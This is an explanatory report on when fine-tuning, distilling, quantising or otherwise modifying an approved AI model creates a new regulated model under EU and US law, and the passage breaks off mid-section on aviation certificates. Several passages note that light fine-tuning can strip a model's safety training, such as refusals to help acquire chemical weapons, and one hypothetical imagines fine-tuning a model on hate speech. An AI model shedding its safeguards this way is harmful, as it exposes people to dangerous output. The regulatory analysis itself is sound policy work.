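# When Modifying an Approved AI Model Creates a New Regulated Model

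## What is a derivative model, and why must per-model approval decide about it?

A derivative model is an AI model made from another model's weights or outputs. Derivatives matter to regulators because several laws and proposals use per-model approval, in which a permission, certificate or set of duties attaches to a particular model rather than to the firm that made it. Such rules must specify what happens when someone changes the model.

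Suppose a regulator approves a developer's language model, and the developer publishes it for download. A firm that sells legal software downloads the model and trains it further on contracts. A phone maker then asks the contract model several hundred thousand questions and trains a much smaller model to reproduce its answers. The regulator has examined only the first of these three models. The contract model began as an exact copy of it, while the phone model contains no part of the other two but may behave much like both. If the phone model gives a user dangerous instructions, the developer can say it never saw that model, the software firm can say it only improved the reading of contracts, and the phone maker can say it copied a model it believed was approved.

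### Weights, and what training them costs

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Its architecture sets the calculations that combine them with an input to produce an answer. During training, software shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next token (a word fragment), and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Whoever has the weights can run and change the model without asking anyone. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

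Regulators often gauge a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. If the developer's model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the software firm then trains all those weights on 100 million tokens of contracts, it uses about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original training compute.

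The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission treats training compute of 10^23 FLOP as the sign of such a model, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes a systemic-risk model, meaning one whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

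### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data or rewards. It comes in several forms, and other methods produce derivative models with little or no training.

| Method | What the modifier does | What the derivative inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples, with every weight free to move | Weights |
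| Low-rank fine-tuning | Freezes the weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter | Weights |
| Continued pre-training | Resumes training on raw text, with a large new collection such as medical papers | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model produce answers, scores them, and shifts the weights towards answers that score well | Both: the weights, and the model's own outputs as practice material |
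| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | Weights, in rounded form |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them | Weights, from several parents |
| Distillation | Trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) | Outputs; weights as well if the student began as a copy of the teacher |

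Low-rank fine-tuning modifies a model by training a small number of added weights. One block of the original weights might be a matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. The modifier leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as W. The modifier can distribute B and A as a separate file, called an adapter, which is useless without the base model, or add their scaled product to W permanently.

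These methods can also be combined. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes training an adapter through the rounding step, so the model being trained is already merged and quantised. Fine-tuning, merging an adapter and quantising then become a single operation. A model's descent can still be traced after quantising, however. *Witness Overlap* (2026) quantised every model in three families and still identified all three founding models and the direction of all 37 parent-child links.

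Distillation can give a model two kinds of ancestor. The phone maker might start its student from random weights, and the student's only ancestor would then be the contract model, whose outputs it learns from. It would be more convenient to start from another company's small open-weight model, which would give the student a second ancestor through its weights.

"Fine-tuning" is an ambiguous term. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model and find that writers use the term for updating all the weights, updating some layers, and training an adapter. They add that the AI Act gives no technical definition of it. Their list also includes prompting and retrieval, which supply a model with instructions or documents while it runs. These methods can change a model's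 behaviour considerably, but they don't produce a derivative model because they don't change the weights.

The person who changes a model often has no connection to its original developer. The legal term for someone who changes a model but is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider is a downstream modifier. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that a modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know how or why the modifier fine-tuned it. Regulators of ordinary products can usually rely on more contact between a manufacturer and whoever alters the product.

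### What per-model approval means today

The EU AI Act attaches duties to each general-purpose AI model but does not require a licence before release. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Since August 2025 the provider has had to write technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. That provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

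So in the EU, "approved" would mean only that the developer in the example has met its duties for that model. The software firm may release the contract model either way, but it needs to know whether it has to do some of this work itself.

High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks patients in an emergency department, are subject to something much closer to approval. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The assessment covers the whole system, including the model and everything around it. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a sufficiently large and unforeseen change, and a third party that makes such a change becomes the provider. These rules do not apply yet. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a 2026 amendment moved their start to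 December 2027 at the earliest. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2027 and 2028.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, observes that the whole procedure depends on judging whether a system is still the same one. In his example, the provider of a triage system retrains it nightly during a respiratory disease outbreak and alters its fairness constraints, while hospital engineers make their own changes. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many of the clinicians want a full re-assessment. The Act does have a concept for changes over time, substantial modification. But Ferrario argues that it has no auditable criterion of its own for deciding whether two copies or configurations that exist side by side count as the same system. Downloadable models raise that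 problem constantly.

Some sectors have approved products one by one for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices individually, including those that contain AI. It can also authorise, together with the device, a predetermined change plan that describes future changes the maker can carry out without a new approval.

General licensing of AI models is still mostly a proposal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites one of the better-known treatments, a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Ezell on the pitfalls and plausibility of an "FDA for AI". President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the US government access to models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,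 2026) calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October 2026, so it was unclear which original models it covered, let alone which derivatives.

### Two errors a rule can make

Every version of per-model approval needs a trigger, some size or kind of change beyond which a derivative counts as a new model.

If the trigger is too low, trivial changes go back for approval. A quantised copy that runs on a laptop and an adapter that teaches a model a company's house style would both need approval, just like a new frontier model. Williams and colleagues describe downstream developers as numerous, spread across the world and ranging from individuals to large corporations, and they warn that regulation can burden the small ones disproportionately. A low trigger could also make models less safe, since a developer who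 needs fresh approval for every repair has a reason to delay repairs.

If the trigger is too high, a materially different model keeps the old approval. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier can raise risk by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening safety features that the original developer put in. Either can happen without bad intent. For example, a later round of training may override a model's trained refusal to help people acquire chemical weapons. The change may also take little data or compute. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, says its writers have seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models with rapid and material effects on capability, using modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. This is an anecdote that names no institutions and gives no measurements, but it fits a wider finding in the technical literature that light fine-tuning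 can remove safety guardrails.

A threshold can strike a sensible balance between the two errors only if it measures something that tracks what the regulator cares about. If cheap changes can matter a great deal and expensive ones very little, a threshold on cost will exempt some important changes and require new approval for some minor ones. Raising or lowering it will only reduce one error by increasing the other.

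The European Commission has chosen to risk setting the threshold too high rather than too low. It says a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, and its indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the original model's training compute (the one-third test). The contract model's modification used one part in 150,000 of the original's training compute, so the software firm would normally owe none of the duties of a model provider. The developer's documentation would, however, describe a model that the firm's customers do not use.

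It is hard to say who should be responsible in that situation. Williams and colleagues point out that the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks it has added, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification. They expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and would impose direct duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still push risk to an unacceptable level.

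### What counts as "the model"

A regulator can hardly judge whether a model has changed without knowing what it consisted of, and the law often doesn't specify this. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The AI Act, for example, defines an AI system, and it defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with certain properties, but it never defines an AI model.

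Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrowed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, roughly a map that the system consults. By 2024 its text also covered the component that turns inputs into outputs and, in some cases, the part that chooses the action. The OECD acknowledged that people interpret the word differently. These differences do little harm in a non-binding document, but they do more in a statute that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

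Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition, in which a model is its trained parameters together with the architecture needed to use them. A system adds an interface and whatever else surrounds the model. Under this definition, an adapter is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters that work only with the rest of the model. A system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model) is not part of the model, and neither is a database from which it retrieves documents. Sun and colleagues are less consistent about safety filters. They accept that an input or output filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but when discussing EU law they class output filters and guardrails as parts of the system.

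The filters matter because developers often sell a model and its filters together. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. If a regulator approved the combination and the developer later released only the weights, anyone who downloaded them would have a model that the regulator had never assessed on its own, even if they didn't modify it.

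Behaviour can also change without any change to the model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at their system prompts, safety settings and interaction design. As Sun and colleagues read the case, no one had modified the model, so a rule about derivative models would not have applied.

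A definition of this kind identifies what has changed but not how much change makes a new model, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does. The European Commission concedes that distillation, quantisation and merging make a model hard to delimit, and its approach depends on who makes the change. Anything a provider does to its own model after starting the large pre-training run, the foundational training that builds general capabilities, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Changes by anyone else fall under a separate test. The same fine-tuning, if large enough, could therefore create a new model when the software firm does it but not when the developer does.

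## When does product law treat a modified product as a new one?

EU regulators had to decide when a modified product becomes a new one long before companies began fine-tuning language models. If a workshop rebuilds an industrial press with a stronger motor and sells it, the original safety assessment may no longer match the machine. The Commission gives its general answer in the Blue Guide, a 2022 notice that explains how EU product rules work. The AI Act's concept of substantial modification comes from the same body of rules.

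### The Blue Guide's criteria

Under the Blue Guide, a product that has undergone important changes or an overhaul after entering service counts as a new product if it meets all of these criteria:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service if the relevant law covers that too.

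The rebuilt press meets the first criterion if its maker never planned for the stronger motor. It meets the second if the motor makes crushing injuries more likely, and the workshop's sale meets the third. If the new motor were only quieter, the law would still treat the press as the old product, however much the work cost.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a modified product that counts as new needs a new conformity assessment, but nobody has to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification did not change. Software has a parallel test, with its own three criteria, for whether a modification creates a new product. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect the product's compliance with the law.

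### Binding versions for machines and software

The Blue Guide is not binding, but two newer laws contain similar tests that are. Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers physical and digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. An update that doubles the speed of a robot arm could qualify if workers then need a new barrier linked to the arm's safety controls.

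The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and most of its obligations start on 11 December 2027. Under Article 3(30), a change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or changes the intended purpose that the original assessment covered. Under Recital 39, a change in the level of risk matters if the manufacturer's risk assessment had not considered it.

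Under the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's guidance on the Act, whether an update is a substantial modification can depend on whether the manufacturer assessed its risks in advance. In one example, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that displays data from factory machines but cannot control them. A new version can adjust the machines' settings and restart them after a fault, a risk the manufacturer had not previously assessed. This is a substantial modification because the product now operates the machines instead of only monitoring them. In another example, a manufacturer sells a monitoring system with automated controls that are switched off. Its original risk assessment covers switching them on later and includes safeguards such as an operator override, so an update that activates them is not a substantial modification.

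A third example in the draft comes closer to AI. An application sorts and displays a user's emails and documents. After an update, it builds behavioural profiles and automatically selects which content to promote or suppress. The draft classes this as a substantial modification because the user no longer controls how the software manages the information.

The Commission published the final guidance, which is also non-binding, on 27 July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's law-firm summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final text is stricter about security updates. These usually count as maintenance, but an update that adds an externally reachable interface or materially alters data flows may be a substantial modification if the vendor did not foresee it in the risk assessment. A vendor could therefore create a new product by fixing a single vulnerability. *European Commission guidance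 on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, stresses that a change counts only for its effect on risk, regardless of its scale. A threshold on training compute instead depends on the scale of the change.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it becomes its manufacturer under the Act, even if they had no part in the original design. If the change does not affect the security of the whole product, the modifier is responsible only for the modified part, and the original manufacturer is responsible for the rest. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the final guidance distinguishes modification from integration. A firm that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted every component.

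### The AI Act, step by step

The AI Act applies the concept to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also have at least one of two effects:

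- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness; or
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the system underwent assessment.

The AI Act sets a lower bar than the Blue Guide in one respect, because an unforeseen change of purpose is enough on its own. The Blue Guide always requires a changed hazard or a higher risk.

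Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. This applies whether the owner passes the modified system on or keeps using it, so the Act also drops the Blue Guide's requirement that someone supply the product. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance.

Article 25(1) determines who has to arrange the new assessment. Under point (b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Under point (c), a third party also becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one.

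Point (c) expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, which are built on a general-purpose model and serve many purposes. It requires no technical change. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a chatbot and builds a recruiting tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model's weights.

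The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment that postponed these rules, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Under the draft guidelines, the Act applies to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date, still given as 2 August 2026, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors of older products a reason not to change their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

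Firms also lack official guidance on where the line falls. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In December 2025 the Commission said that guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain would follow in 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). Its May 2026 draft described the Article 25 guidelines as still in preparation. The Commission does not appear to have published them, or the guidelines on substantial modification, since then.

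### A recruitment system and four ways to change it

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The conformity assessment covers only ranking candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings.

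CERRE considers the retailer's changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Promotion is a distinct high-risk use, so the intended purpose has changed, and the new data and video feature may also alter the system's performance and risks. The retailer would then become the provider under Article 25(1)(b).

CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial. Article 3(23) gives at least a conditional answer to each.

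**Using the system for every job.** Suppose the retailer adds no data or features but starts ranking applicants for all its vacancies, from shelf-stacking to accountancy. This is probably a substantial modification, because the definition refers to the assessed purpose, which was limited to entry-level retail jobs. CERRE is less sure, because recruitment for other jobs still falls within the same listed use. It asks the Commission to specify how large such an expansion must be to count.

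**Retraining on fresh data.** The retailer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose stays the same, so the only question is whether retraining affects compliance. If the vendor planned for this retraining in its assessment, and the new model stays within the limits set there, the modification is not substantial. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the new model performs. Suppose the original model wrongly rejected 10 per cent of both qualified women and qualified men, while the retrained model wrongly rejects 13 per cent of the women and 7 per cent of the men. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is unchanged, but the system now treats women worse and may no longer meet the requirements. If it doesn't meet them, the retraining is a substantial modification. The retailer cannot know until it has measured the new model's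 errors for each group.

**Changing the scoring weights.** HR uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and the training data stay the same. Ordinary adjustments are probably not substantial, since the vendor evidently expected customers to use the settings page. An extreme adjustment might be substantial. For example, if the vendor tested the system with work experience counting for 20 to 40 per cent of the score, a retailer that raises it to 90 per cent is relying on an assessment that did not cover that setting.

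**Swapping the underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's predictive accuracy. Unless the original assessment planned for the swap, this is probably a substantial modification, because accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements. That is less certain if accuracy only improves, since a better system may comply just as well as before. The vendor is already the provider and remains responsible, but it would need a new conformity assessment. A rule about derivative models might not cover this change, because the vendor has exchanged one finished model for another without modifying either. Product law can still cover it because it treats the model as a component of the system.

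The vendor can influence whether a modified product counts as new through the scope of its first assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because after a broad assessment, fewer later changes would need a new assessment.

The test can also miss risks that arise when several systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds for patients recovering on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Judged on its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems were validated with the old scores, and the ward alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

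### A general-purpose model has no baseline

All these tests compare a modified product with an earlier assessment and an intended purpose. But the AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for a general-purpose model, though it does place duties on the provider. Such a model also has no single intended purpose that a modifier could depart from.

The test in Article 3(23) cannot distinguish a harmless modification of a general-purpose model from a dangerous one. When the software firm trained an open-weight model further on contracts, the change could not fall outside the initial conformity assessment, because there was none. It could not affect the model's compliance with the high-risk requirements, because those apply to systems. It also hardly changed the intended purpose, since the developer had offered the model for almost any task involving text. The result would be the same on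 all three points if the firm had also removed the model's safety training.

On its face, Article 25 does not fill the gap, because its rule on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, find this unsatisfactory. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original provider did not make the change and may not know about it. If only original providers have duties, the organisation has none of the safety duties that the Act attaches to systemic-risk models. A chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it produces hate speech, so the high-risk rules do not help either, and nobody would have to evaluate the new model.

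Hacker and Holweg base their solution on Recital 109 of the Act, under which a provider's duties after a modification should be limited to that modification. They take this to mean that a modifier can become a provider. They would apply Article 25(1) to general-purpose models by analogy and ask whether the modification has substantially increased a relevant risk, such as discrimination or help with biological weapons. The argument is reasonable, but a recital helps interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself. Hacker and Holweg accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

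Judging whether risk has increased still requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the original model. A modifier that keeps a copy can run the same tests on both versions, even if no regulator has approved the original. But Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that case-by-case statistical testing can be onerous for firms that only fine-tune. Because even light fine-tuning can change a model a lot, these firms cannot safely skip the tests, and they have to guess which behaviours to test.

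The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address a similar problem with general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines would treat the provider as intending those uses, and the system would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's marketing promotes them.

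Hacker and Holweg argue that if an HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of even a few candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if staff check the results by hand. But point (c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the chatbot's seller did not exclude recruitment as a use, the draft guidelines imply that the system was high-risk from the start, and the seller would have the provider's duties.

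CERRE is more hesitant about such cases. It says it is unclear whether HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates have changed the assistant's purpose, and it warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Article 25(1)(c) is even harder to apply to AI agents, because it is written for cases where a person changed the purpose. An agent with access to a company's files and software might begin sorting job applicants as part of a broader task, although nobody had decided to use it for recruitment.

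### Staying below the trigger

Becoming a provider under the AI Act is expensive, and so is breaking the Act, so firms have a reason to look for ways to avoid its burdens without openly violating it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue.

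Yew and colleagues describe three ways a firm can reduce its duties under the Act. It can place its product outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or fit the product into a category with lighter duties. For example, it might have a person nominally make each decision and argue that the software is not autonomous enough to count as an AI system. This may not make the software any safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI.

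In one of Yew and colleagues' historical examples, after the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little documented avoision of the AI Act itself, so their paper is better evidence of firms' incentives than of how firms behave.

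AI developers can similarly choose methods that use no training compute, such as system prompts, filters and retrieval. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive with one that retrieves them from a nuclear regulator's files. The second may be far more dangerous, but a trigger based on compute would apply to neither. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid provider status, and think firms should do so.

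The substantial-modification test is harder to avoid by switching techniques, because it depends on a change's effects. If the retailer's HR department turns its screening system into a promotion tool with a new system prompt, the purpose changes just as much as it would after retraining. Firms can more easily avoid the test through how they classify and describe a system. CERRE notes that a provider may declare that a system for an Annex III use is not high-risk if the system performs only a preparatory task. Article 25(1)(b) then does not apply to later modifications, because it covers only high-risk systems. The main check is that a market surveillance authority can reject the classification, but only if it notices the problem.

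### Who pays when a modified product causes harm

The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, and EU countries have until December 2026 to write it into national law. It explicitly includes software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer.

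Article 4(18) of the Directive defines a substantial modification using the product-safety rules that apply to the product. If those rules set no threshold, the Directive uses a test much like the first two Blue Guide criteria. The modification must make an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act supplies the threshold for AI, so that a new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would be straightforward for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models it depends on their disputed analogy with Article 25. If a court rejected the analogy, it might apply the Directive's own test, and a modifier with no duties under the AI Act could still be liable as a manufacturer.

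A firm that retrains the navigation model of a delivery drone and sells the modified drone may have to pay for the damage if the retrained model steers the drone into someone's house. If the drone crashes because of a faulty battery that the firm never touched, the firm has a defence, because Article 11 limits a modifier's liability to the part of the product affected by the modification. The original manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control. A substantial modification also restarts the period after which claims expire.

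The Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. If the retailer's modified system unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant would have to rely on national law, including discrimination law, where liability can also arise without fault.

When both the original model and the modification may have contributed to a harm, Hacker and Holweg would again compare the two versions. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier should be liable. If it does, the original provider should be liable, and if the modification made the problem worse, both may be liable for the whole loss. To show that the fault was in the original model, a modifier therefore needs to keep a copy of it.

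## Can an old approval cover planned or small changes?

Under the AI Act, a vendor can retrain a high-risk system without a new conformity assessment if it planned for the retraining in the first assessment. The Act gives little detail on what such a plan must contain. US medical device law is much more detailed on this point, because the FDA authorises devices one by one and makers of medical AI want to retrain their products regularly.

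### Predetermined change plans for medical devices

Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and new types of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo.

After a device is cleared, its maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a submission. For smaller changes, the maker mainly has to keep records.

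Retraining a diagnostic model will often meet this test, since retraining is usually meant to change how well the model performs. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to authorise a predetermined change plan together with the device. According to the FDA's non-binding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts, and the 2025 version keeps the same three.

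The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether every copy will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting more types of camera or scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the original patients. The device must keep its intended use.

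The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data out of training. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release the change.

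The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of making all of them.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker checks each update against it:

1. If the plan describes the change and the maker followed the protocol, the maker documents the change and releases it.
2. If the plan does not describe the change, the usual trigger for a new submission applies.
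3. If the plan describes the change but the maker departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission.

Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, also stress that a plan helps only a maker that follows it exactly.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a fixed margin of the original model's. The guidance leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If testing shows that a retrained model gives significantly fewer false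 alarms and still detects at least 88 per cent of emergencies, the maker can release it without a new submission.

In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but its plan included no method for testing predictions, so it needs a new submission. In another example, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model for exactly the patients named in its plan, but it also needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard.

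Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the new version had to perform no worse than the old one in patient subgroups.

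### Why each retrained model needs its own test

The procedure described in a plan can produce both good and bad models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* tested this by training nine models to detect false answers, 59 times each with four different amounts of training data. For one combination of model and data amount, most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but roughly one in five missed the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

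A single good result is therefore weak evidence for a retraining plan. It takes about 59 runs in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a procedure's failure rate is below 5 per cent. If the rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 straight successes would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. In the same paper's survey of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only three had documentation that gave results from more than one run.

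The FDA's protocol deals with much of this problem by requiring tests of the new model itself, but it is harder to apply when each hospital's copy retrains on local data. In the paper's experiments, a procedure that never failed on one task failed in most runs after adaptation to a related task, so a hospital could not rely much on a maker's good record elsewhere.

Change plans also work best when a few numbers can specify what the device should do. An assistant that answers open-ended medical questions has no equivalent of the alarm software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

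### The AI Act's exemption for changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea, an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must specify the changes at the initial conformity assessment and record them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to describe in detail the changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. A provider that retrains a model only occasionally can reach the same result through the general definition of substantial modification.

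*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and treats the FDA's scheme as the most developed example to follow. Suppose the vendor of a recruitment system writes in its plan that it will retrain the model every quarter on recent job applications and check it for bias. The FDA would want to know which data the vendor will use, what result counts as a pass and what the vendor will do if the model fails. It is unclear whether the AI Act requires any of these details.

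The two schemes also differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale and can authorise the device without the plan. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore exempt its own planned changes, and no outside body has to examine the plan unless a market surveillance authority later asks for the documents.

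### Certificates for changing someone else's aircraft

A predetermined change plan covers the maker's own changes. Aviation law also has a certificate for people who change a product they did not make.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A later change to the design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The FAA can accept minor changes under an agreed method without first seeing the supporting data, but an applicant for a major change must submit supporting data.

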